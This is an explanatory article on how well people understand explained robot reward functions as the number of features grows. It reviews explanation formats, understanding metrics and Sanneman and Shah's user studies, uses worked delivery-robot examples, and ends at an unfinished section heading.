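# How well people understand explained reward functions as the number of features grows

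## Reward functions, their features, and the ways to explain them

A reward function is the rule that scores an agent's behavior. The agent, such as a delivery robot, a robot arm or a self-driving car, plans its actions to collect as much reward as it can, so a person who knows the rule can in principle work out what the agent will do. Researchers in human-robot interaction therefore show people the rule and test whether they can predict the robot's behavior or spot that it has learned the wrong thing. Most of these rules combine several features. A feature is a measurable aspect of the behavior or situation, such as steps taken or distance from people, and its weight is how much one unit of it adds to or subtracts from the reward. A rule with two features takes little effort to read, but one with many more is harder, and a small set of user studies has looked at how people's understanding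 changes as the number of features grows.

### The linear reward function

In nearly all of these studies the reward function is a weighted sum. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, give the standard form, here written out for k features:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

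The state s is the situation the agent is in. φ(s) lists the values of the k features in that state, and w lists their weights, which set the trade-offs between them.

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives a small example in which a robot carries a package across a grid of squares. Its reward function has three features, with weights of −3 for going through mud, +3.5 for recharging the battery and −1 for every action. Suppose the direct route to the destination takes five actions. On one map, a single patch of mud lies in the way, and going around it takes two extra actions. On another map, two patches lie side by side, and going around them takes four extra actions.

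| Map | Route | Actions | Mud | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch | Direct | 5 × −1 | −3 | −8 |
| One patch | Detour | 7 × −1 | 0 | −7 |
| Two patches | Direct | 5 × −1 | −3 | −8 |
| Two patches | Detour | 9 × −1 | 0 | −9 |

The robot goes around the single mud patch but straight through the double one. The second result depends on Lee and colleagues applying the penalty when the robot moves out of mud, which appears to mean that two adjacent patches are penalized only once. If each patch carried its own penalty of 3, the direct route on the second map would score −11 and the detour would score higher. A person who thinks "mud: −3" applies to every muddy square will therefore predict the wrong route on that map, even though they were shown the correct weight. By the same arithmetic, a recharging station is worth two extra actions (a net gain of 1.5) but not four (a net loss of 0.5).

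The table totals each feature along the route and then applies the weights once, which works because the reward is linear. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) write the reward of a whole route τ as R(τ) = w·φ(τ), where φ(τ) is the sum of the feature values over all the states the robot passes through. They use θ for the weights instead of w.

Only the ratios between the weights matter for behavior. Weights of −30, +35 and −10 would send the robot along the same routes. Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, removes the ambiguity by scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which turns the three numbers into roughly −0.64, +0.74 and −0.21. The rule is the same, but these numbers are harder to interpret. A person has to understand that mud carries the same penalty as three actions and that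 a recharge offsets the penalty for three and a half. A rule with k features has k − 1 independent ratios. Shi and Knox (2026) also use this fact in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* when they fit weights to people's preferences.

Shi and Knox defend using weighted sums because linear rewards are easy to interpret and compute with, and because a designer can put any nonlinearity inside the features. Their example features for driving include trip duration in seconds, trip cost in dollars and peak acceleration. Engineers may write such features by hand, but Merker and colleagues note that a robot can also learn them, or a language model can propose them from a description of the task. However, a complicated feature still counts as one item in an explanation, even though it is harder for the reader to understand.

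To act on a reward function, an agent needs a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It finds one by planning for high reward on the map at hand, so the two maps above call for different policies even though they share a reward function. Lee sees this as a reason to teach people the reward function, which still applies in places where they have never seen the robot. He also warns that working out the best behavior from numerical weights takes mental planning that people find hard, especially when there are many features or the features interact. Because someone can know every weight and still predict the wrong route, researchers measure knowledge of the weights separately from the ability to predict behavior.

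### Why a robot would show people its reward function

Robots often infer the weights from people rather than being given them, for instance by inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that look for weights under which a person's demonstrated behavior would score well. This inference can fail without any visible sign. In Merker and colleagues' example, someone teaches a robot arm to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table, concentrating on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions. The arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell from these demonstrations whether the laptop is unimportant or the teacher was too occupied to attend to it, and it later carries the coffee uncomfortably close to the laptop. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem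 as a gap between what the robot has learned and what the human thinks it has learned.

In the delivery robot example, seeing the learned weights helps a teacher choose a useful demonstration. Suppose the teacher wants the penalty for mud to be 3, but the robot has so far learned 1.5, with the penalty for each action still at 1. A demonstration on the two-patch map wouldn't help, because the direct route is best under either weight. On the one-patch map, the detour is best under the intended weight, but the route through the mud is best under the learned one. A teacher who sees "mud: −1.5" can pick that map at once, while one who doesn't see the weights has to guess or wait until the robot drives through mud.

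People seem to reason about the robot they are teaching. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, build their account of robot learning on the premise that a person considers what the robot will infer from their actions when choosing them, which requires some idea of what the robot already believes. In their conference paper *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, use the title phrase for an arrangement in which information flows both ways between person and robot. Sanneman (2023) argues in her doctoral thesis, which has the same main title, that direct feedback about what the robot has learned lets people teach it more efficiently.

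Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, Huang (2019) had people teach simulated and real robots to sort objects. Feedback from the robot made it easier for teachers to select informative examples and made their estimates of the robot's ability more accurate. However, the real robot gave feedback by looking toward the action it expected next, and no one saw a list of weights. The result therefore supports telling teachers something about the state of the learning, but doesn't show what form that information should take.

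### Six explanation formats

Sanneman and Shah sort explanation formats by whether they show a person the features of the reward function or the behavior that follows from it.

Explanations can show features in three formats. A direct display lists every feature with its weight, which takes three lines for the delivery robot. A feature subset lists only some of the features with their weights. Leaving out the recharge line hides the reason for a detour on a map with a station, but loses nothing on a map without one. An abstraction merges several features, or several situations, into one broader item. If the robot's rule also penalized gravel, puddles and ice, an abstraction might group them with mud as "bad ground", which would hide any differences between their weights. Designers can make such groupings by hand, and Sanneman, Tucker and Shah generate them automatically by grouping situations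 that earn similar rewards.

Demonstrations and policy summaries show behavior. A demonstration is an example of what the agent does, from which a person infers the reward function. If the delivery robot takes a two-action detour around mud but declines a four-action one, the observer can conclude that mud costs at least two actions and at most four, but not that it costs exactly three. A policy summary is a selection of situations, with the agent's action in each, meant to convey how the agent behaves overall. Some methods pick the situations where a careless choice would do the most damage. The two formats overlap, and Lee treats his own teaching demonstrations as a contribution to policy summarization.

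Reward decomposition explains partly the reward function and partly the agent's choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as splitting the reward into components that a person can understand and showing how much each one counts for or against a particular action. The values shown are usually Q-values, which give the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes an action now and follows its policy afterwards. An ordinary Q-value combines all the components. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a method in which the agent learns a separate Q-value for each one. At the start of the one-patch map, a chart of these values would give the direct route −3 for mud and −5 for actions, and the detour 0 for mud and −7 for actions. These values are labelled by feature but apply only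 to one choice in one place. The chart doesn't show the weight for an action, so a reader would have to divide −5 by the number of steps to find it.

### Feature count and other kinds of complexity

A reward function can be hard to explain for reasons unrelated to its length. Sanneman and Shah distinguish four kinds of complexity: the number of features, how interpretable each feature is, how complex the environment is, and how many tasks the person has to handle at once.

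Even in a short list, some features can be much easier to interpret than others. "Action taken" needs no explanation, while Lee and colleagues give aggressiveness in driving as a feature that is hard to define. The environment can also grow while the list of features stays the same. Lee obtained 25,600 possible demonstrations for a delivery robot with three features by moving only the robot, its cargo, the mud and the recharge station. A list of six weights that is readable at a desk may be useless to someone who is also supervising other machines. In her thesis, Sanneman calls the demands of simultaneous tasks "task complexity" and distinguishes them from "reward complexity", her term for the number of features. She also treats the number of agents in the team as a separate variable.

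*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) found that more features went with worse understanding and higher workload, the mental effort that a task demands. But understanding can vary widely even when the number of features stays the same. Lee and colleagues tested 216 people on three grid worlds with three features each, and the participants predicted the best route in 86 percent of the easy tests and 40 percent of the hard ones. Roughly speaking, the hard tests required people to know the weights more precisely to find the route. Comparing a short reward function with a long one therefore reveals little about the effect of feature count unless the test questions are about equally demanding.

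### Rewards without a list of features

Nearly all the studies use linear rewards with a few named features. Lee says his methods are for reward functions that break down cleanly into separate, meaningful features, and he assumes that people know the features and lack only the weights.

A reward function learned by a neural network may have no such list of features. The best-known examples are reward models, networks that score a language model's answers and stand in for human preferences during training. They too can end in a weighted sum. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examines one whose final step multiplies 4,096 internal values by 4,096 weights, but none of those values has a name. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains an additional network to extract features with recognizable meanings, such as "ethical considerations". This produces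 16 times as many features as there are internal values, so a model with 4,096 internal values would have 65,536 features, with up to 192 active for any one answer. Zhang and colleagues considered it infeasible to interpret so many by hand and had a language model describe them.

An explanation of a reward function can be misleading as well as long. Nadaf split the scores of two reward models into the contributions of their internal parts, then swapped those parts and measured how much the score changed. The rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Displaying those contributions directly could therefore mislead even a reader who studied all of them.

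## Measuring whether a person understands a reward function

Researchers have to test readers to find out whether an explanation of a reward function works. Some studies ask readers to rate the explanation, and others ask them to predict the agent's next decision. Sanneman and colleagues note that researchers had validated few of these measures in experiments with people. They build on situation awareness, a concept from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Situation awareness means noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. Someone who has read the delivery robot's three weights has the facts but may still be unable to predict its route.

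### The four tests proposed in 2021

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) proposes two tests of what people know about the features and two of what they expect the agent to do.

In a free-response test, people describe the reward function in their own words. Someone who has studied the delivery robot might write that it avoids mud and tries to recharge. The researcher compares this answer with the true list and finds two of the three features, but not the penalty for each action. The test is demanding because people have to recall the features without a prompt. The researcher also has to decide whether an answer like "it avoids bad terrain" counts as mentioning mud.

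Feature sub-selection avoids that problem by giving people a list of candidate features and asking which ones the reward function contains. Suppose the candidates are mud, recharging, actions, gravel and noise, and the reward function contains the first three. A person who picks mud, recharging and gravel has made two correct picks and one wrong one, and has missed actions. One simple score divides the number of features in both the person's selection and the true list (two) by the number in either (four), which gives 0.5.

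The other two tests use trajectories, which are the sequences of states and actions in a single run, such as a route across the map. In one test, people see alternative trajectories and choose the one that earns the most reward, and the researcher counts the correct choices. In the other, called best demonstration, people try to produce the best trajectory themselves, and the researcher calculates its reward under the true weights.

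The 2021 version of best demonstration divides by the reward of the optimal trajectory alone, so a worse route can score higher than the best one when rewards are negative. On the delivery robot's one-patch map, the best route earns −7 and the direct route through the mud earns −8. The direct route therefore scores −8 divided by −7, or 1.14, while the best route scores 1.

### Scoring a ranking and a route

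In later work, Sanneman and colleagues asked people to rank a given set of features by importance, meaning the size of the weight regardless of its sign. Their feature ranking score breaks each ranking into pairs and compares the person's pairs with the true ones:

FR = (pairwise rankings found in both sets) / (pairwise rankings found in either set)

The delivery robot's true order is recharging (3.5), mud (3) and actions (1), which gives three pairwise rankings: recharging above mud, recharging above actions, and mud above actions. A person who swaps mud and recharging gets the first wrong and the other two right. The true set and the person's set contain six rankings in total, but two appear in both sets, so the score is 2/(6 − 2) = 0.5. One mistake in three pairs halves the score because the true ranking and the mistaken one both count in the denominator.

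Because the ranking leaves out the sign, squares worth −1 tie for first with squares worth +1 in a sample answer that Sanneman and colleagues showed to participants. By the same rule, someone who thinks the delivery robot gains 3 points for driving through mud would get a perfect score. A study that uses this ranking needs a separate question about which features add to the reward and which subtract from it.

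For best demonstration, Sanneman and colleagues use a formula that also takes account of the worst possible trajectory:

BD = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξᴴ)) / (R(ξ*) − R(ξ⁻))

Here ξ* is the best trajectory, ξᴴ is the person's and ξ⁻ is the worst, and R gives the reward of each under the true weights. The numerator is the person's regret, the reward lost by not taking the best trajectory. Dividing by the difference in reward between the best and worst trajectories puts the score between 0 and 1, even when every reward is negative.

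Suppose routes on the one-patch map may take at most nine actions and may not visit a square twice. The worst route then takes nine actions and goes through the mud, for a reward of −12. A person who draws the direct route loses 1 point of a possible 5 and scores 0.8.

In Sanneman and colleagues' survey, the explanation stayed on the screen while people answered both questions, so their scores measure how well they could read and use an explanation in front of them. Someone who saw the weights an hour before supervising a robot would also have to remember them, which is probably harder with ten features than with two.

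### Why the two scores can disagree

A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. For example, two people, Ana and Ben, might each misremember part of the delivery robot's reward function.

| | True | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | +3.5 | +3 | +3.5 |
| Mud | −3 | −3.5 | −1.5 |
| Each action | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Feature ranking score | | 0.5 | 1 |
| Route, one patch of mud | Detour | Detour | Direct |
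| Route, two patches of mud | Direct | Direct | Direct |

Ben ranks the weights in the right order but thinks the penalty for mud is half its actual size. He calculates that on the one-patch map the direct route earns −6.5 and the detour −7, so he wrongly picks the direct route. His ranking doesn't reveal this mistake because it doesn't show the ratios between weights, and the robot's choice depends on those ratios.

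Ana has the wrong order, but her errors are too small to change either route. Such cases are common because, as *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) notes, infinitely many reward functions lead to the same optimal policy. A difference between two reward functions therefore doesn't prove that they call for different behavior. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues likewise consider it wasteful for a robot that learns from people's preferences to learn every reward parameter exactly when many settings produce the same behavior. They propose that it learn only enough to get the behavior right.

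Whether Ana knows enough depends on where the robot will go next. Suppose two routes have the same length, but only one passes through a patch of mud and a recharging station. The true weights give that route an extra 0.5 points, so the robot takes it. Ana thinks it loses 0.5 points and predicts the other route. The first two maps couldn't reveal her mistake because neither involves a trade-off between mud and recharging.

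Three features form three pairs that could conflict, five form ten, and ten form 45. A study that uses the same few maps at every feature count will therefore leave more of these conflicts untested as features are added, and people with large gaps in their knowledge of the reward function may still get every route right.

Planning mistakes also pull the two scores apart, and a clearer list of weights may do little to fix them.

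### The 2023 validation study

*Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) examined whether the various scores measure one kind of understanding or several. The study covered four metrics of reward alignment, the similarity between a person's reward function and an agent's. Researchers can use such metrics to check what an agent has learned from a person or what a person has learned from an explanation.

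In her thesis, Sanneman describes the design as an experiment with human participants followed by a factor analysis. Factor analysis is a method for finding a smaller number of underlying factors that could explain how several scores vary together across people. If understanding a reward function were a single ability, people who did well on one metric would tend to do well on the others, and one factor would be enough to explain the scores.

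The analysis found two kinds of alignment between a person and an agent. Feature alignment is how similar their features and weights are, and policy alignment is how similar the resulting policies are. Applied to explanations, these correspond to feature understanding and policy understanding. Feature ranking measures feature understanding and best demonstration measures policy understanding, so a study that reports only one of them misses part of what its participants did or didn't understand.

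The evidence for policy understanding is weaker. Sanneman and colleagues report that factor loadings, which measure how strongly a score is linked to its underlying factor, were lower for the policy measures than for the feature measures in the 2023 study. They think this is because people also have to work out the optimal policy from the reward function. A lower loading means that more of the score comes from other things, which could include planning skill, carelessness or luck. Studies that measure policy understanding therefore need more maps or more participants to detect a difference of the same size.

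Four metrics are also few for a factor analysis with two factors, since that leaves an average of only two metrics per factor. Factor analysis alone can't establish that a high score makes someone better at teaching or supervising a robot. That would require comparing people's scores with how well they do those tasks.

### Do scores compare across feature counts?

To find out whether understanding falls as features are added, a researcher has to compare scores from reward functions with different numbers of features. For feature ranking, this comparison is misleading unless the researcher corrects for guessing.

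Consider people who have learned nothing and rank the features at random, without ties. With two features there is only one pair, so they score 1 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 0.50. With three features there are six equally likely orders:

- One order gets all three pairs right and scores 1.
- Two orders get two pairs right and score 2/4 = 0.5.
- Two orders get one pair right and score 1/5 = 0.2.
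- One order gets no pairs right and scores 0.

The average is (1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 + 0)/6 = 0.40. In general, k features form n = k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and a person who gets m of them right scores m/(2n − m). Random rankings get half the pairs right on average, and when there are many features, nearly all of them get close to half. The average score for random rankings therefore approaches (n/2)/(2n − n/2) = 1/3 as k grows.

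| Features | Pairs | Average score of a random ranking | Score with two neighbors swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.34 | 0.96 |

People who understand nothing would thus appear to understand less with five features than with two. Most of this drop occurs between two and four features, so it can distort a study that compares two features with five but hardly affects one that compares five with ten.

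The last column shows a distortion in the opposite direction. A person who swaps two neighboring features loses the whole score when there are two features, but 0.04 when there are ten, so the score for people who make one small mistake rises with the number of features. Whether the scale exaggerates or hides a fall in understanding therefore depends on how much the participants know.

The usual correction for guessing subtracts the chance level c from the score and divides by the room left above it:

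corrected score = (FR − c) / (1 − c)

A random ranking then averages 0 at every feature count, and a perfect one still scores 1. Suppose a group averages 0.70 with two features and 0.62 with five. The corrected scores are 0.40 and about 0.41, so the apparent fall disappears. Researchers could instead report the share of pairs that people rank correctly, which averages 0.5 for guessing at any number of features. With either method, a single swap still lowers the score by different amounts at different feature counts, so it also helps to report how many pairs people got wrong.

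The chance levels in the table apply only when neither ranking has ties. Sanneman and colleagues let people give equally important items the same number, and many squares in their explanations shared a value. When there are ties, a researcher can simulate random answers to the actual question and use their average score as c. People also rarely guess at random. Most would assume, without being told, that a delivery robot avoids mud. A control group that answers without seeing an explanation gives a more realistic baseline, provided the study includes one at each feature count.

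Feature sub-selection can have the reverse problem, where adding features raises the score of a person who understands nothing. Suppose the list always has eight candidates and this person picks them all. Under the overlap score described earlier, they get 2/8 = 0.25 if the reward function has two features and 6/8 = 0.75 if it has six. Choosing between two trajectories is safer in this respect because guessing gives 50 percent at any feature count, although the choices can become harder or easier as features are added.

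### Guessing a good route

Best demonstration gives partial credit, so even poor guesses can earn high marks. On the one-patch map with a limit of nine actions, suppose that a person picks at random among five routes:

| Route | Reward | Best-demonstration score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 actions, no mud | −7 | 1 |
| 5 actions, mud | −8 | 0.8 |
| 9 actions, no mud | −9 | 0.6 |
| 7 actions, mud | −10 | 0.4 |
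| 9 actions, mud | −12 | 0 |

The average is 0.56. A person who ignores the weights and always draws the shortest route scores higher, at 0.8. If the rules allowed longer routes and the worst of them earned −27, the same shortest route would score 0.95. The score depends partly on how bad the worst route is, which can change when features are added. A new penalty that nearly everyone avoids would widen the gap between the best and worst routes, which would raise scores even if nobody understood the reward function any better.

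Sanneman and colleagues ran an experiment in which people collected colored samples on a grid. They found no clear link between explanation quality and the best-demonstration score, and attributed this to a high rate of success by chance. Some participants chose the optimal path even after seeing completely uninformative explanations.

The rules of the task made lucky guesses more likely. Participants had to draw a shortest path of nine squares between opposite corners of a five-by-five grid, which leaves only 70 possible paths. Even if just one was optimal, a random guess would have a 1 in 70 chance of finding it, and many of the other paths would share most of its squares. Sanneman and colleagues also suggest that the result was weak because the explanation showed values on a chart of colors, so people had to transfer them to the grid before they could plan. In another experiment, where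 the values appeared on the grid itself, better explanations did go with better paths.

The correction for guessing works here too. With a chance level of 0.56, it lowers the direct route's score from 0.8 to 0.55. Researchers can also report how many people found the optimal route, and choose maps where overlooking any one feature loses a lot of reward.

### Workload and the NASA-TLX

Most of these studies also measure workload, which depends on the mental resources a task demands and those the person has available. They usually use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. Its six questions cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how well people think they performed, effort and frustration. Sanneman and colleagues used 21-point scales from "very low" to "very high" and, in part of their analysis, gave each participant a separate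 baseline because some people rate every task as harder than others do.

Researchers can instead measure workload by giving people a second task and seeing how much their performance drops, or by recording heart rate or eye movements. The questionnaire is cheaper and works in an online survey, but it relies on people's own reports of their workload. Because one of its questions asks how well they think they did, a person who confidently misunderstood the reward function may report a lower workload than someone who noticed a difficulty and worked through it.

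Participants in Sanneman and colleagues' surveys filled in the workload questionnaire after each scenario, along with the ranking and route questions. The instructions referred to the effort of understanding the values, but people may not separate that from the effort of answering the questions. Ranking ten features takes longer than ranking two, even with a good explanation, so some of the extra workload reported with more features could come from the test itself.

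Reported ease can't replace a prediction test, because workload and understanding have no fixed relationship. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, direct information about the reward supported understanding well, but giving people all or nearly all of it was associated with higher workload. Someone who chose a format by workload alone could therefore reject one that helps people understand the reward. An explanation that assigns every situation the same value would be about as easy to read as possible, but it would give people no information about what the agent will do.

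In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between reward functions, with and without a number that measures how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviors matches a person's own. With this number, their success rate at picking reward functions that led to good policies rose by 41 percent, and their workload fell by a factor of 1.5. Both improvements were statistically significant, but their size is uncertain because there were so few participants.

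## The experiment that varied the number of features

The main evidence on feature count comes from experiments that Sanneman and Shah published in July 2022 as *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*. They used a broad range of formats to explain reward functions of differing complexity to people, then tested how well people understood the functions. The results bear on whether people understand a reward function less well when it has more features, and on which formats help them most when it has many.

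Sanneman and Shah had proposed this kind of experiment a year earlier, in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*. They distinguished four kinds of complexity there, and the 2022 paper studies one of them, the number of features.

### Findings on understanding and workload

Reward functions with more features went with lower understanding and higher workload. The formats also differed from one another:

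| Format | Understanding | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Direct display | Effective at every level of complexity | Higher, as with any format that gives full information |
| Abstraction | Better than all the others except direct information | Lower when there were many features |
| Other formats | Worse than abstraction | Higher if they gave nearly all the information |

Participants also rated abstractions more favorably when the reward function had many features. Sanneman and colleagues later described these abstractions as hand-crafted groupings of key features, so the result applies to groupings that someone had thought about. Careless groupings might do much worse.

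Sanneman and Shah report results for direct information and full information separately. A direct display provides information that is both direct and full, so it improves understanding and increases workload.

Workload was also higher when people received nearly full information, so cutting one feature from a list of ten probably saves the reader little effort. To reduce workload noticeably, a designer would have to cut many more features or merge them into groups.

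Full information doesn't raise workload in every setting. Sanneman and colleagues reviewed earlier work on explainable AI and found that explanations reduced workload in some studies by giving people critical information, increased it in others, and made little difference in several. The same could happen with reward functions. Someone who needs to know whether the delivery robot will go around gravel can find the answer in a full list, but has to guess if the display shows only a penalty for "bad ground".

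### Whether direct display escapes the decline

The finding that direct information was effective at every level of complexity could mean that people who saw the weights understood a long reward function as well as a short one. It could also mean that they understood the long one less well, but still better than people who saw something else. The invented scores below show how either could produce the same overall decline.

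| Format | Few features | Many features, case A | Many features, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct display | 90 | 88 | 70 |
| Abstraction | 80 | 54 | 60 |
| Demonstration | 70 | 38 | 50 |
| Average | 80 | 60 | 60 |

In both cases the average drops from 80 to 60 and direct display stays in first place. In case A, scores with direct display barely fall, so a designer could add features without worrying much about whether readers will understand the explanation. In case B, direct display loses 20 points like every other format, so its lead stays the same.

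A researcher can tell these cases apart only by testing whether the effect of feature count differs between formats (an interaction). The average effects of format and feature count aren't enough. Sanneman and Shah describe direct information in their abstract as effective across complexities, which fits either case. That supports choosing a direct display when understanding matters most, but it doesn't establish that the display reduces the effect of a longer reward function on people's understanding.

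Sanneman and Shah tie the workload result for abstractions specifically to settings with high complexity. This makes sense because grouping twelve features into four saves the reader eight items, while grouping three into two saves only one.

### The 2021 prediction

In the 2022 experiment, the two most effective approaches were direct information and abstraction, both of which show features. Sanneman and Shah's 2021 proposal had predicted that formats showing behavior would do better in complex domains than formats showing features. That prediction was plausible because a list of weights gets longer with every added feature, while a route across a map is still a single route.

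One likely reason is that people can learn little about the weights from a single route. In the earlier example, two of the delivery robot's routes showed only that the penalty for mud is between two and four times the penalty for an action. This is a loose estimate of one ratio between weights, and a reward function with ten features has nine independent ratios. If each ratio took two routes to estimate this loosely, a person would have to watch 18 routes and combine what they learned, while a direct display of the weights would need ten lines.

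The tests may also have favored lists. When asked which feature matters most, people who can see the weights can copy the answer, while people who have seen only routes have to work it out. People who have seen similar routes have a better chance of correctly answering questions about the robot's next route. A single conclusion about "understanding" could therefore combine a large advantage for lists in feature understanding with a small advantage, or none, in policy understanding.

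The prediction was also broader than the test, since a domain can be complex even when the reward function is short. For example, a robot whose reward function has only two features might work in a warehouse full of narrow aisles. Reading the two weights would take a few seconds, but planning a route would be hard, so seeing the robot's routes could help more than seeing its weights. The 2022 findings are evidence against the prediction for long reward functions, but they don't settle whether it holds for difficult environments.

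### Simultaneous tasks and larger teams

Sanneman extended this work in her 2023 thesis, which presents experiments across multiple domains. The experiments varied the number of features, how many tasks a person had to do at once when they received the explanation, and how many agents shared the work. Multitasking may matter because a supervisor who reads a list of ten weights while answering a radio may miss a call or skip some of the weights.

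Sanneman concluded from the experiments that direct and complete information about the reward function helps people but also increases their workload. Abstractions were a promising way to balance this benefit against the workload, provided they suited the domain, the context and the user.

The right abstraction depends on the user. A pedestrian who wants to stay out of the delivery robot's way may need to know only that it avoids bad ground. A groundskeeper deciding whether to clear the mud or the gravel first needs to know which one lowers the robot's reward more, and grouping the two hides this.

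More surprisingly, participants rated scenarios with larger teams of agents more positively than those with smaller teams. Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple plans that don't depend on what the others are doing may be easier to interpret than a few agents with complex plans.

For example, a single robot with five parcels for five addresses can visit them in 120 orders, and an observer has to work out which order earns the most reward. If five robots carry one parcel each, there is no order to work out. Much of this advantage would disappear if the robots had to wait for one another in a narrow corridor, because the observer could no longer consider each robot separately.

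These results are ratings, and people can like a scenario without predicting it any better. The teams also divided up a given set of tasks, so adding agents left less for each one to do, and team size changed together with the complexity of each plan. The result therefore doesn't show that people would welcome extra robots with additional jobs of their own.

A larger team does not necessarily mean a shorter explanation. A person has three weights to learn if five robots share one reward function with three features, but 15 if each robot has its own three features.

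### The shape of the decline

Sanneman and Shah report that understanding was lower for more complex reward functions. In their abstract they give the direction of this difference, without its size or the feature counts behind it. A direction alone can't show how understanding changes with each added feature. Suppose people predict 80 percent of routes correctly with three features and 50 percent with nine. At least three patterns fit those results:

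| Pattern | 3 features | 6 features | 9 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| Early drop | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Late drop | 80% | 80% | 50% |

An experiment that compares only three features with nine can't distinguish these particular patterns. Adding a group with six features would distinguish them, but it wouldn't locate a threshold precisely. If people still scored 80 percent with six features, scores could drop suddenly at seven, eight or nine, or decline gradually from six to nine.

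How much a designer gains by removing features depends on how understanding declines as features are added. If it declines steadily, removing any feature helps a little. If the drop comes late, cutting a reward function from six features to four doesn't help, while cutting it from nine to six helps a great deal. The reported direction of the effect isn't enough to support a rule such as "people can handle seven features", or to estimate how people would cope with a reward model that has tens of thousands of features.

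### Changes that come with an added feature

The researchers chose which reward functions to show, so they could directly compare ones with few features and ones with many. But adding a feature usually changes other things too, and any of those changes could lower people's scores.

Suppose a researcher gives the delivery robot a fourth feature, a penalty of 2 for passing an occupied office. The explanation gets longer, and the map has to show offices as well as mud and recharging stations, so people have more to read and look at. The number of pairs of features that could conflict rises from three to six. People may also wonder what counts as "occupied".

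How the new feature affects route predictions depends on where the office is. On the one-patch map, the detour earns −7 and the direct route earns −8. If an office stands beside every seven-action detour, those detours earn −9, so the robot drives through the mud and anyone who overlooks the new feature predicts the wrong route. If the office is in a corner that no good route passes, the detour is still best, and people who overlook the feature can still predict the right route. Both maps use a reward function with four features, but people's predictions would reveal that they had overlooked the office only on the first map.

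A researcher can remove some of these differences by drawing the offices on the map for both groups and telling everyone that only the listed features count. The map then looks the same whether the reward function has three features or four. The researcher can also choose maps where the best route wins by the same margin in both cases, as in this example, where the margin is 1 point before and after adding the office. The scores would still need a correction for guessing at each feature count.

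The length of the reward function is also hard to separate from the length of the explanation. In a direct display, every feature adds a line. The abstract of the 2022 study links the higher workload to the number of features in the reward function, but when Sanneman and colleagues summarized the study two years later, they linked it to more complex reward explanations.

When reward functions had many features, abstractions were associated with lower workload, even though grouping features for display doesn't remove any from the robot's reward function. At least part of the extra workload therefore seems to depend on how much the explanation shows. Later experiments by Sanneman and colleagues support this. They varied the amount of detail in the explanation instead of the number of features, and workload rose with the detail. The robot can therefore keep a long reward function without every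 user having to read all of it, although a shorter explanation may leave out something the user needs.

### Participants and replication

The result could differ among the people who might use these explanations at work. Sanneman discusses possible uses in industrial robotics, in planning for the Mars rover Curiosity and in search and rescue. A rover planner might work with the same features for months and memorize their weights, which could make a long list much less of a burden. A search-and-rescue team might have only a few seconds to read an explanation, so even a short list could be too much. Measuring the effect for either group would require testing people with that experience, under similar time pressure.

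As of December 2026, there was no known independent replication of the 2022 result. The thesis experiments and the later work on the level of detail in explanations provide related evidence, but Sanneman took part in all of it, and Shah supervised the thesis and co-wrote the papers. A weakness in their shared methods could therefore affect all of these studies.

Other user studies on explaining rewards made different comparisons. Merker and colleagues had people teach a real Franka robot arm and compared three ways for the robot to request feedback. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants chose between robot behaviors in two tasks, answering ten questions in each. The researchers varied what the robot assumed about the reward at the start and whether it explained its questions. Neither study compared shorter reward functions with longer ones, so they can't confirm or contradict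 the decline that Sanneman and Shah found.

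## Why each added feature makes prediction harder

To predict a robot's route from its reward function, a person has to remember the weights, use them to score each route, and find the route with the highest score. A longer reward function can add work at every step, so the lower understanding that Sanneman and Shah measured could come from any of the three. They had already warned in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* that people might struggle to reason about many features at once, and that those who could might still be unable to turn the weights into an optimal plan. A designer needs to know which step fails, because keeping the weights on the screen helps people remember them but doesn't help them score routes or find the best one.

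Most of the detailed evidence on how people remember and combine information comes from outside robotics. Psychologists have asked people to interpret graphs and make judgments from several clues, and computer scientists have asked people to predict a small model's output.

### How the work grows

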